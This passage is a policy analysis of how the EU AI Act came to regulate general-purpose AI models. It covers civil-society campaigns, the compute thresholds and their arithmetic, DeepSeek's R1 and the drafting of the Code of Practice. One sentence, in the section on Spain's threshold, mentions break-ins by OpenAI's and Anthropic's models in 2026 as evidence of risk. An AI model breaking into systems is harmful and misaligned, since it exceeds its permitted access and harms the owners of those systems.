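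They also argued that even the richest companies would probably avoid the cost of making their technology more transparent unless the law required it. As evidence, they quoted a paper co-written by a former OpenAI board member that describes investment in more interpretable models as a "reducible cost". They misread the term. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the paper, was studying how companies and governments can make their promises credible. It defines reducible costs as costs that somebody pays up front and may be able to offset later. The definition does not imply that companies will refuse to invest in interpretable models, and it even suggests a commercial reason to do so, since they may recover the money.

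A better argument for the same conclusion is that the developer pays for a thorough bias study, but most of the benefit goes to its customers and to non-customers such as the job applicant. A competitor that skips the study saves money, and a developer that publishes its results may be embarrassed by them. A purely voluntary scheme would therefore probably produce too few studies, though a customer with enough bargaining power could insist on one.

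The joint paper describes the proposed contents of the cards as current industry practice, so the governments could reply that developers already published this kind of information. But if careful developers were already doing so, a legal duty would have added very little to their work and would mainly have affected the others.

Keller and Warso also compared AI with social media, which in their view had developed out of public view until the EU passed the Digital Services Act. A separate coalition took the comparison further in *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*, an open letter from the campaigning organisation Avaaz about two weeks before the final talks. Its twelve signatories also included the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), AI Forensics, Corporate Europe Observatory and the Future of Life Institute. They wrote that the EU's voluntary codes on disinformation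 and hate speech had failed, and that platforms changed their services only once the Digital Services Act required them to assess and reduce the harm they caused.

A company can also leave a voluntary code, as Twitter did when it withdrew from the EU's code on disinformation in May 2023, six months before the joint paper.

The comparison is fair but not exact, because the social media codes committed platforms to acting against content that kept people on the site, while a model card commits a developer to publishing information. Anyone can see whether the developer has published it, but it is much harder to tell whether the testing behind the card was any good. Voluntary codes would therefore have been weakest at ensuring thorough testing, which matters most to the people a model affects.

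The three governments' joint paper provided for an outside body that could check the model cards, and for possible sanctions later. Both provisions were very weak, since the governments wrote only that the body "could" check and that sanctions "could" follow. Some critics exaggerated this weakness, including Jascha Bareis, who wrote in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the proposal meant little more than lofty principles with no external check and no means of sanction.

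### The case for leaving models alone

DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a statement by 33 representatives of the digital industry published on 23 November, supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. The signatories wrote that only 8 percent of European companies used AI, against an EU target of 75 percent, and that barely 3 percent of the world's AI start-ups worth more than a billion dollars came from the EU. They said strict rules might destroy the new European developers that were just emerging, or drive them abroad.

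They also warned that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to comply with the Act. They took this figure from a study for the Commission, where it refers to a small company that places one AI-enabled product on the market, not to a model developer. It is a weak argument for sparing developers, because a small company would still have to meet the high-risk rules for its product, with less help from the developer.

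DIGITALEUROPE proposed letting companies decide among themselves who is responsible for what. AlgorithmWatch had argued in September that this does not work when one side can dictate the terms, and the industry statement does not address that problem.

The governments had a stronger point when they objected to "un-tested norms". The April brief had itself warned that methods for evaluating general-purpose models were still in dispute. A law that set the wrong tests could have stayed in force for years. DIGITALEUROPE and the German AI Association added that nobody could reliably define the "high-impact" models that would face extra duties, and AlgorithmWatch also thought the Spanish criteria were too vague.

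This is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of the law, but a much weaker reason to leave out duties to keep records, tell customers how the model works, or publish a summary of the training data. Keller and Warso concentrated on such duties. They wanted every developer to disclose how it had trained its model, what data it had used and what resources the training had taken, and they supported leaving research and early prototypes out of the Act.

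The Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code of conduct, provided the law added basic information duties for all models and binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental standards for models with systemic risk. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, a meeting on 27 November ended without progress because Spain would not go beyond codes of conduct. The same day, six technology associations asked for "co-regulation", in which public authorities and companies would work out the rules together. Table.Media reported that Germany's own data-protection authorities had sided with the Parliament by the end of the month. The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a new Spanish mandate on 1 December.

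### What the broad coalition asked for

The organisations that attacked the joint paper in November mostly did so separately or in small groups. The much larger coalition around EDRi also published statements during the trilogue, and it wrote about other matters most of the time:

- In July 2023, thirteen groups drafted Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, and 151 organisations backed it. AlgorithmWatch, ECNL, the ICCL and the Hermes Center were among the drafters. The statement has 18 demands. Eight concern accountability and the rights of people affected by AI, eight concern surveillance by police, migration and security authorities, and two come under the heading of lobbying by large technology companies. The very last demand is for "a clear set of obligations" on providers of general-purpose AI, so that smaller companies and users do not have to bear them.
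- On 23 October, twelve groups wrote to the Parliament's two lead negotiators. In Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023) they defended bans on biometric mass surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing, as well as the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. They did not mention foundation models.
- On 29 November, sixteen groups wrote to the Council, according to EDRi's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023). They asked for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public places and for no arbitrary exemptions for police, migration and security authorities. The letter itself has nothing on foundation models, but a footnote refers readers to the July statement for the coalition's fuller demands.
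- On 8 December, 70 organisations and 34 individuals signed EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), which concerns only AI for policing, migration and security.

The state of the negotiations explains the October and December letters. In October, foundation models seemed close to a settlement, while police use of facial recognition was a major obstacle. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023) reported that by the early hours of 7 December, negotiators had agreed on provisional terms for general-purpose AI but were stuck on law enforcement. A campaigner who wanted to change the text on 8 December therefore had good reason to write about the police.

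This explanation fits the letter of 29 November less well. The signatories included no objection to self-regulation, though a sentence would have been easy to add and they were writing to the Council, where France, Germany and Italy were holding up the talks over foundation models. AlgorithmWatch signed nine days after calling the governments reckless, and the ICCL signed two weeks after Shrishak's article, so neither organisation can have been indifferent to the issue. They seem to have used different statements for different purposes.

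The coalition's membership also helps explain its focus on state surveillance. The sixteen signatories included Fair Trials, which works on criminal justice; the European Network Against Racism; and PICUM, a platform for the rights of undocumented migrants. Their members and clients encounter AI mainly when police or border authorities use it on them, and a joint letter has to cover what all its signatories care about. Other groups had different priorities. The consumer organisation BEUC complained in October about the unclear plans for generative AI, and the Avaaz coalition rejected voluntary codes and demanded assessments of the effects on fundamental rights in the same letter.

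Amnesty International took part in the EDRi coalition and also answered the three governments directly. In a statement on 27 November, its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, began with the governments' opposition to regulating foundation models and accused them of giving in to industry. She then turned to mass surveillance, policing, welfare and borders, where she said AI did well-documented harm to marginalised people. She did not say what developers of foundation models should have to do. Like AlgorithmWatch, she worried that the EU would lose the rest of the law over a dispute about models.

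The Hermes Center campaigned on both biometric recognition and foundation models. At the end of November, Don't Spy EU published an article that was half about biometric recognition and half about an open letter in which sixteen academics opposed codes of conduct for foundation models. The Hermes Center, AlgorithmWatch, the ICCL and The Good Lobby Italia signed the letter of 8 December, as did Paul Keller in his own name.

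The letters show that the groups were more prepared to risk losing the AI Act over banned practices than over foundation models. On 8 December they wrote that "no AI Act deal" was worth legalising tools of oppression. The day before, Daniel Leufer of Access Now had called the proposed text on banned practices "an absolute disgrace" and told the Parliament not to accept a deal on that basis. In their November statements on foundation models, none of the groups said that no law would be better than one without rules for developers. Don't Spy EU came closest when it wrote that self-regulation "must be stopped at all costs".

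The groups explained this in the letter of 29 November, arguing that incomplete bans would "legitimise rather than limit" police surveillance. On that view, a bad compromise on policing could leave people worse off than no law. A law without duties for model developers would have been a missed opportunity, but its high-risk rules would still have protected the rejected job applicant, because they covered the company that sold the ranking program and the employer that used it.

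## Why did AlgorithmWatch object to singling out models by size, and what did the final deal adopt?

The Spanish compromise that AlgorithmWatch criticised in November had already changed several times. The Commission had first suggested two levels of duties, orally, at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October 2023, as reported in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Spain worked the idea out in a note to the member states' ambassadors on 17 October, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It proposed separate duties for three groups of companies:

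- Providers of any foundation model would document the model and its training, evaluate it with standardised tests, give information to downstream providers and let them test it.
- Providers of "very capable" foundation models would also hire outside testers vetted by the planned AI Office, set up a system for assessing and reducing risks, and undergo regular checks by independent auditors.
- Providers of widely used general-purpose AI systems would need outside testing and risk management too, even if the underlying model was nothing special. Spain provisionally put the line at 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users.

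The Spanish presidency described very capable models as those that go beyond the state of the art and may not yet be fully understood. It admitted that nobody had good tools for measuring or predicting such capabilities. It therefore proposed to identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and to set the threshold at the level of the best models expected in 2024 or 2025. The provider of a model above the threshold could try to show that it was not very capable, and the AI Office could exceptionally include a model below the threshold.

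Spain presented draft legal text on 5 November, according to Tech Policy Press. Models in the upper level were now called "high-impact". The definition quoted by AlgorithmWatch covered models that were trained with "large amounts of data", had complexity, capabilities and performance "well above the average for foundation models", and could spread systemic risks along the value chain. The Parliament's two lead negotiators responded with their own four criteria, which had firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*.

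### The five objections

AlgorithmWatch first objected that such vague wording would create considerable legal uncertainty. It was right, because the average depends on which models one counts and falls when developers release more small ones. A developer could therefore have ended up in the upper level without changing its model.

A numerical threshold would solve most of this problem, and Spain soon proposed one. Its text of 28 November, also published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 operations. But the same text defined those capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, as the final Act still does, and it is hard to say which models count as the most advanced.

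Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested a method to the Commission's research centre, the JRC, in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. A regulator would test models on knowledge, mathematics and programming, combine each model's scores into one figure, and compare it with the figure for a reference model. They used GPT-4o as their example but left the choice of reference model to the regulator, and that choice determines which models count as having high-impact capabilities.

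AlgorithmWatch also objected that the amount of data or compute used to train a model doesn't measure its effects on society, safety or fundamental rights. It wanted the Commission and the AI Office to develop other criteria with help from social scientists, civil society and affected communities, but didn't propose any itself.

This is a fair criticism of the November definition, but less so of Spain's earlier plan. That plan, set out in the Council of the EU's October note, suggested counting the high-risk applications built on a model, and its rules for widely used systems depended on the number of users. On 1 December Stanford CRFM, a university research centre on foundation models, proposed basing the whole upper level on demonstrated impact. It suggested measures including the numbers of paying customers, downstream applications and users, but acknowledged that the number of customers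 was the only one of these that all developers would know directly.

Such measures also come late. If the language model behind the recruitment program described earlier qualified by its number of users, its developer would take on the extra duties only after the program had ranked many applicants. That delay may be tolerable for bias, which does more damage as more people use the model, but it would be a poor way to deal with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

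Still, AlgorithmWatch had identified a real gap. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the JRC, argued that a widely used model can shift public opinion or reinforce prejudice even if its capabilities are ordinary. The researchers expected such harms to be less severe than those of a dangerously capable model but thought they were "almost certainly materialising right now". Their argument is plausible, but their examples are hypothetical and they did not measure the harms.

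A size threshold need not limit which risks a provider must assess. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei (2025) and other negotiators of the Act insisted that the criteria for designating a model are separate from the risks its provider must assess. On their reading, regulators could designate a model by its compute, and its provider would still have to examine it for discrimination. This reading does not address popular models that stay below the threshold.

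AlgorithmWatch also disputed the assumption that large models are the dangerous ones. It argued that a large model trained on lawful, well-chosen data might be safer than a small one, and that an ill-intentioned user can do a lot of harm with an average model. Even supporters of a threshold accepted the second point. But Spain's October note used size to find the models that people understood least, so that somebody would test them, rather than as a measure of danger.

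Large models may also not become fairer as they improve. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) cites research in which advanced models still discriminated, but covertly. This finding is compatible with AlgorithmWatch's claim, which was only that large models may become safer if their developers take care over the data and fundamental rights. But it suggests that those developers should have to check whether their models discriminate.

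AlgorithmWatch thought that Spain focused too much on the conduct of developers and did not properly divide responsibility between them and the companies downstream. It also thought that developers could avoid responsibility through their terms of use as long as they made reasonable efforts to detect abuse, and it expected those efforts to be a "paper tiger".

Spain's version was stricter than the Council's old Article 4c, which had required measures against misuse only once a developer learned of it. Under the October note, a developer that excluded high-risk uses would have had to take measures to detect and prevent them. A footnote in the Council of the EU's November text gave the example of a system that refuses to answer certain prompts. A recruitment company would have found it harder to build its ranking program on a model whose developer had ruled out recruitment. A developer with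 millions of customers may well miss some prohibited uses, but AlgorithmWatch offered no evidence either way.

Its argument about the division of responsibilities was stronger, because neither version explained what the developer, the software company and the employer would each owe a rejected applicant.

Finally, AlgorithmWatch objected that Spain was postponing the monitoring of systemic risks until models had become even more powerful. It feared this would distract from the unchecked use of personal data, the reinforcement of inequality, the exploitation of data workers and environmental damage.

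Spain had aimed its threshold of 10^26 at future models, and it would probably have covered no model on the market in November 2023. This was sensible, because the law would not apply for some time and the best models would have changed by then. The risks of more capable models were also real, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 showed.

The November text neglected present harms. It defined systemic risk as a serious negative impact on products, capital, services and society as a whole, and named national security, public policy and public health, but not fundamental rights.

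### The case for counting compute

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that works on global catastrophic risks, wanted stricter rules for the most capable models and a compute threshold to identify them. Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, argued that compute is easy to measure and correlates strongly with a model's performance. Bas also argued that a threshold would spare small developers and let lawmakers demand more of the few companies above it. The suggested threshold was 10^24 operations, which only seven models exceeded in October 2023.

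The best argument for classifying models by training compute is probably that regulators can measure it early in a model's life. Heim and Koessler make this point in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) and note that outsiders can verify the measurement. A company has to reserve many chips before it trains a large model, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before it can know how many users the model will have or exactly what the model will be able to do.

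The argument about small firms is valid but limited. Training costs rise with compute, so a threshold mostly catches companies that can pay for testing, and a volunteer group like EleutherAI would be unlikely to reach it. Small companies that build on other people's models gain less from the threshold. They may even be worse off, because a developer below it does not have to test for systemic risks before selling to them.

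Bas acknowledged the weaknesses of a compute threshold. The price of compute halves about every 30 months, so smaller companies will gradually be able to reach a fixed threshold. Better algorithms let developers achieve the same capabilities with less compute. Some narrow systems, such as models for drug discovery, need little compute and are still dangerous. Bas therefore wanted regulators to use other benchmarks as well.

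Parts of the industry rejected the idea altogether. The European AI Forum, Aleph Alpha and two other companies wrote in the forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) that the number of operations has no correlation with capabilities beyond showing that a model may be large. This is much too strong, since researchers have repeatedly found a correlation, though a loose one. The forum wanted the level of duties to depend on openness instead, with outside testing only for closed models. Google (2023) wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to develop the evaluations that would determine which models the rules covered. This would have given companies a large say in whether the rules applied to them.

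AlgorithmWatch and Bas disagreed less than it seems, because AlgorithmWatch worried mostly about harms from wide use and Bas about harms from rare capabilities. A law can have a separate test for each, as Spain's October plan did.

### What the December deal adopted

The deal of 8 December kept two levels of duties. The duties now in Article 53 applied to all providers of GPAI models, and those in Article 55 also applied to providers of models with systemic risk. Negotiators considered thresholds between 10^21 and 10^26 operations before settling on 10^25, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. That is a tenth of Spain's figure, so the extra duties applied to models much closer to those already in use.

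As in Spain's plan, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can try to rebut. The definition of systemic risk now included effects on fundamental rights, which was a clear improvement on the November text. In other respects the deal was weaker than Spain's proposals:

- Spain's November text had expressly required every provider to evaluate its model. In the final law that duty applies only to models with systemic risk.
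- The vetted outside testers and the regular audits in the October plan had already disappeared by late November, and the negotiators did not bring them back.
- In Spain's November text, 10,000 registered business users were enough to presume that a model belonged in the upper level. In the final law this number became one of the criteria that the Commission weighs when it designates a model itself.
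- Spain had wanted the AI Office to collect complaints from citizens about foundation models. The Commission described no such channel when enforcement began in 2026.

Several of the criteria for designation in Annex XIII of the Act concern the model itself, such as its number of parameters, the size and quality of its training data, and its benchmark results. The version in the Official Journal of the EU (2024) also lists the model's reach, measured against a threshold of 10,000 business users, and its number of registered end users. This partly met AlgorithmWatch's complaint about effects on society. But a model that crosses the compute threshold is automatically presumed to qualify, whereas the Commission has to decide to designate a smaller model, even one with millions of users.

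A simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute for most language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Two examples, which match the sizes of Llama models that Meta released in 2024, fall on either side of the threshold:

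- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25, which is almost four times as much as the threshold.

The smaller model would have crossed the threshold if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The calculation doesn't depend on what those tokens contain or who uses the model, so the smaller model's training compute would be the same even if every employer in Europe used it to rank applicants.

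In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission kept the threshold at 10^25 operations and added two other compute thresholds. A model normally counts as a GPAI model if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider of a GPAI model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would be 2.1 × 10^24 operations, far more than a recruitment company would use. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also lets a company introduce a bias with a little extra training without having to produce the documentation that Article 53 requires of model providers.

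The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, but had not done so when *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), by Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, recommended raising it to 10^26. The paper argued that the current threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that the regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced.

They also found that training compute had become a less reliable guide to capabilities, partly because newer models do more of their computing when answering questions. They acknowledged that more efficient algorithms would be a reason to lower the threshold, but the regulator's limited staff was a reason to raise it. Raising it would leave even more of the widely used models to the Commission's discretion.

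### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with some of the best American ones and quickly became popular. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues wrote that the compute DeepSeek reported using was below the threshold. They added that the AI Office could still designate R1 under Annex XIII, for example because of how many business and end users it had.

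Designation would bring DeepSeek under Article 55, but the AI Office would first need to know how many people use R1. Röttger and colleagues proposed that large providers report their monthly users, which would work for DeepSeek's own app. But DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so other companies can run copies that DeepSeek can't count or correct. Stanford CRFM had suggested in 2023 that companies declare which models their products use, which would help with the counting.

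It is also unclear how much designation would do about ordinary harms. A systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* raised the question of whether this excludes well-known risks that smaller models share, even when those risks become systemic. If so, the AI Office could designate R1 because many people use it, yet be unable to make DeepSeek address the bias those people encounter. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues had a similar fear about the draft Code of March 2025, which they thought would have let DeepSeek ignore bias and disinformation altogether.

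Other laws may work faster. By March 2025 several European data-protection authorities had already opened investigations into the app and the model behind it.

### The demands of 2023 and the final Act

| Demand | Result | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for model developers | Met | Articles 53 and 55, which the Commission can enforce with fines |
| A definition that does not depend on the developer's intention | Met | GPAI models are defined by what they can do |
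| Lighter duties for open-source developers | Met | No duty to document the model for regulators or downstream companies, unless it poses systemic risk |
| A public summary of training data | Met | Required of every provider |
| Help for companies downstream | Partly met | A right to information, but no general duty to help them comply and no test of whether contracts with model developers are fair |
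| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights by developers and deployers | Partly met | Among developers, only those whose models pose systemic risk; among deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services |
| Selection of models by their effect on society | Partly met | Numbers of users count only if the Commission decides to designate a model |
| Limits on environmental impact | Partly met | Developers record energy use in their documentation but do not have to reduce it |
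| Rights for people harmed, against any company in the chain | Mostly left out | Complaints to national authorities and, for some high-risk decisions, an explanation from the deployer; no reversed burden of proof |
| Independent checks on developers' assessments | Left out | Adversarial testing for models with systemic risk, which the developer may do itself |
| Access to data for researchers and civil society | Left out | Nothing comparable to the Digital Services Act |
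| Protection for the workers who help train models | Left out | No duty for developers |

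## How did civil society take part in writing the Code of Practice, and how much say did it have?

Campaigners who had lost arguments over the December 2023 deal got another chance when the AI Office organised the drafting of the Code. A month before the deal, AlgorithmWatch had complained that civil society had no place in the planned forum for voluntary codes. The AI Office did include civil-society groups, which could comment on three drafts, but developers met privately with the drafters in every round, and most developers reportedly received the final text before publication.

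### How the drafting worked

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited applications to take part. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting of the plenary, the body of all participants, on 30 September. They included model developers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, rightsholders, academics and civil-society groups. The plenary had four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with the most advanced models, covering how to assess systemic risks, how to reduce them technically, and how companies should govern this work.

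Thirteen independent experts, not the plenary, wrote the Code. The AI Office had appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment during the working-group meetings or in writing within two weeks. The experts then decided which comments to adopt.

The drafting went as follows:

- 23 October 2024: the chairs hold their first workshop with model providers.
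- 14 November 2024: the first draft appears.
- 19 December 2024: the second draft appears. The working groups discuss it in the week of 13 January.
- 11 March 2025: the third draft appears. The AI Office had planned it for the week of 17 February, as it announced in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants have until 30 March to comment.
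- 2 May 2025: the legal deadline passes without a final text. The AI Office explained that it wanted to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.
- 10 July 2025: the Commission publishes the final Code, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties of model providers begin to apply. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counted 40 measures in it.

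Participants had different opportunities to influence the text:

| Participants | Contact with the chairs | Other influence |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary members, including civil society | Online working-group meetings on each draft | Written comments |
| Model providers | The same meetings, and private workshops in each round | Written comments, and the choice whether to sign the Code |
| Member states | Meetings through the AI Board | The Board's assessment of whether the Code was adequate |

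The European Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. It did not break these totals down by type of participant, so they don't show whose comments changed anything.

### Which groups took part

BEUC, the consumer organisation, contributed from September 2024. The best evidence of other groups' involvement is a joint letter that sixteen organisations and individuals sent to the Commission in March 2025 about fundamental rights and child protection in the third draft. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the signatories said they were all engaged in detailed argument across the Code. They included three of the digital-rights groups introduced earlier (CDT Europe, ECNL and ARTICLE 19), as well as Avaaz, the children's-rights organisation 5Rights Foundation, the European Writers' Council, and two frontier-safety advocates,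 Pour Demain and The Future Society.

EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and Access Now, the three groups most prominent in the 2023 debate, did not sign the main joint protest of 2025. They may still have taken part in drafting the code, since BEUC and Reporters Without Borders both did so without signing the protest. In 2023 EDRi's coalition wrote mostly about policing and migration, which have little to do with a code for model developers. This might explain the missing signatures, but that is a guess.

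Participating took a lot of time. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, civil-society groups often relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. Participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before receiving it. The third draft arrived late and without warning, and they had 19 days to comment on it. An organisation with one policy officer had to choose which chapters to read properly, while a large company could assign several specialists to each.

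Civil society was also a small part of the plenary. In *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, put civil society's share at 11 percent and industry's at nearly half, but gave no source. Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. The two complaints are compatible, since "industry" also covers trade associations and the many companies that only use models. These shares were not very important, because the chairs were not counting votes, and it mattered more who could explain an objection to them in person.

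### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, published its investigation with the German group LobbyControl on 30 April 2025. They argued that large technology companies had used "structural advantages" to weaken the Code. Much of their account comes from unnamed sources, but the Commission's own publications confirm the most important part.

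The providers' main advantage was their workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) describes these as a chance for developers to "discuss directly" with the chairs, in addition to the working-group meetings. The first took place three weeks before the first draft, so developers could influence how the chairs approached the task as well as correct their wording. The workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not identify who said it. The AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to the whole plenary, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that it never did.

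Fifteen American companies were on the reported list of invitations, nearly half of the total. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Everyone else met the chairs in large online meetings. Participants submitted questions beforehand on the platform Slido, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said that during the meetings participants could react to other speakers only with emojis, but the Commission said they could comment. Both may be partly right, since the investigation also mentions speaking slots. Presumably a few people spoke by arrangement and the rest listened.

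A popularity vote also favours questions with broad appeal, such as those about deadlines, over technical ones whose importance few participants would recognise, such as how to test a model for discrimination. Groups could have organised votes for each other's questions if they had known who else was there. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of the individual participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards.

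The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is wrong, because the Commission had advertised a separate channel for developers.

It had offered a better defence in October 2024, when it argued that developers have to apply the Code and know things about their models that outsiders do not. Chairs who never talked to them in detail might have asked for tests that nobody could carry out. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. This defence justifies holding workshops with developers, but it does not explain why the groups that represent people affected by AI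 had to wait until the third draft for their own.

That workshop took place on 24 March 2025, in the same week as the fourth round of workshops for developers and six days before the last deadline for comments. The consumer organisation BEUC thanked the chairs for the workshop in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) and praised their openness and constructive approach throughout the process. Van der Geest, however, said the organisers had told civil society at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible, and that this showed they regarded its input as "secondary at best".

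The two disagreed about the chairs' attitude more than about the facts. BEUC also recognised that little room was left for substantial changes, so it limited its comments to transparency and the list of systemic risks. It still found "significant shortcomings" in the draft. The chairs may well have been friendly and willing to listen while working to a timetable that made most of what they heard in March useless.

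### The consultants

The AI Office had also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS to help run the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about the two consultancies to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Wavestone helps French companies introduce Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot and received a partner award from Microsoft in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns a lot from selling generative AI services. The investigation had also found that Google, Meta and Microsoft are paying members of CEPS.

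Collecting questions and preparing meetings gave the consultants some influence over what the chairs heard. According to the investigation's unnamed sources, they also reviewed or summarised written comments, which is more sensitive because a busy chair may read only the summary of a long submission. The two groups gave no example of a distorted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

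### Leaving or staying

Reporters Without Borders left the discussions on the Code on 2 April 2025. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* reports that it left because the draft had no safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry had overwhelming influence on the process. The organisation was worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation. De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, reports that its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the Code did not contain "a single concrete provision" against the dangers AI poses to reliable information, and that his organisation had not been heard.

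Other groups considered leaving too. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that staying allowed the AI Office to "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might let the minimum requirements sink further. Both worries were reasonable. The Commission later presented the Code as the work of more than a thousand participants, and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders". But a group that left gave up its right to comment, and nothing suggests that the departure of Reporters Without Borders delayed the Code or made the chairs reconsider.

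Developers could make a much more serious threat, which was to refuse to sign. The Code is voluntary, so it would have been nearly worthless without the largest companies. Meta's chief lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation. One civil-society representative expected the drafters to give developers "enough to get them to sign", though not everything they wanted. The signatories of the March letter feared that the chairs were under great pressure to shrink the Code so that more companies would accept it.

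This probably explains the companies' influence better than the workshops do. If the AI Office had given civil society as many meetings as the companies, the chairs would have heard more about discrimination and disinformation, and might have found better wording for some measures. But they would still have needed signatures from companies such as Google, and not from groups such as ARTICLE 19.

### Did the companies' access change the text?

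Corporate Europe Observatory's best evidence comes from confidential papers by Google and Microsoft. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be treated as an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. The order of events fits the claim that lobbying worked but does not prove it, since the chairs could have reached the same view for their own reasons.

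The papers also complicate the argument about workshops, because any effect they had may have come through national governments. Google and Microsoft had submitted them to member states, which had their own meetings with the chairs and would later assess the Code through the AI Board. Civil-society groups could lobby those governments too, as the Italian campaigners had in 2023, but few groups have staff in many capitals.

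The groups also had influential allies. On 25 March, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act protested to Virkkunen about the treatment of fundamental rights in the third draft, and the signatories of the joint letter relied on that protest. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that, after the final Code appeared, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Politicians have an interest in claiming credit, but it still seems likely that the civil-society groups achieved more when legislators repeated their objections than through Slido.

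### The last stage

The chairs did not publish another draft after March. They revised the text in private for more than three months, during which most participants had nothing to comment on.

In an opinion article of 30 June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a small number of leading American companies privileged access. When the Code came out, Benifei and four other members of the Parliament alleged in a letter that the Commission had allowed elements on public transparency to be removed at the last minute, and that weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risks had entered the text. They asked why most model providers had reportedly received the full final draft when nobody had consulted the Parliament on such important changes.

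If this is true, it is more serious than the complaint about workshops. Everyone could read the three public drafts and respond to what the companies had asked for, but nobody outside the small circle that saw the last version could answer objections to it, and any company in that circle knew this. The claim calls for caution because the letter qualifies it with "reportedly", and neither Nemitz and Oueslati nor Andrews identified a specific sentence that a company had persuaded the chairs to remove.

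The developers did not get everything they wanted either. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, called the final Code overly prescriptive and complained that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs were worse than in the previous draft.

### Verdicts on the published Code

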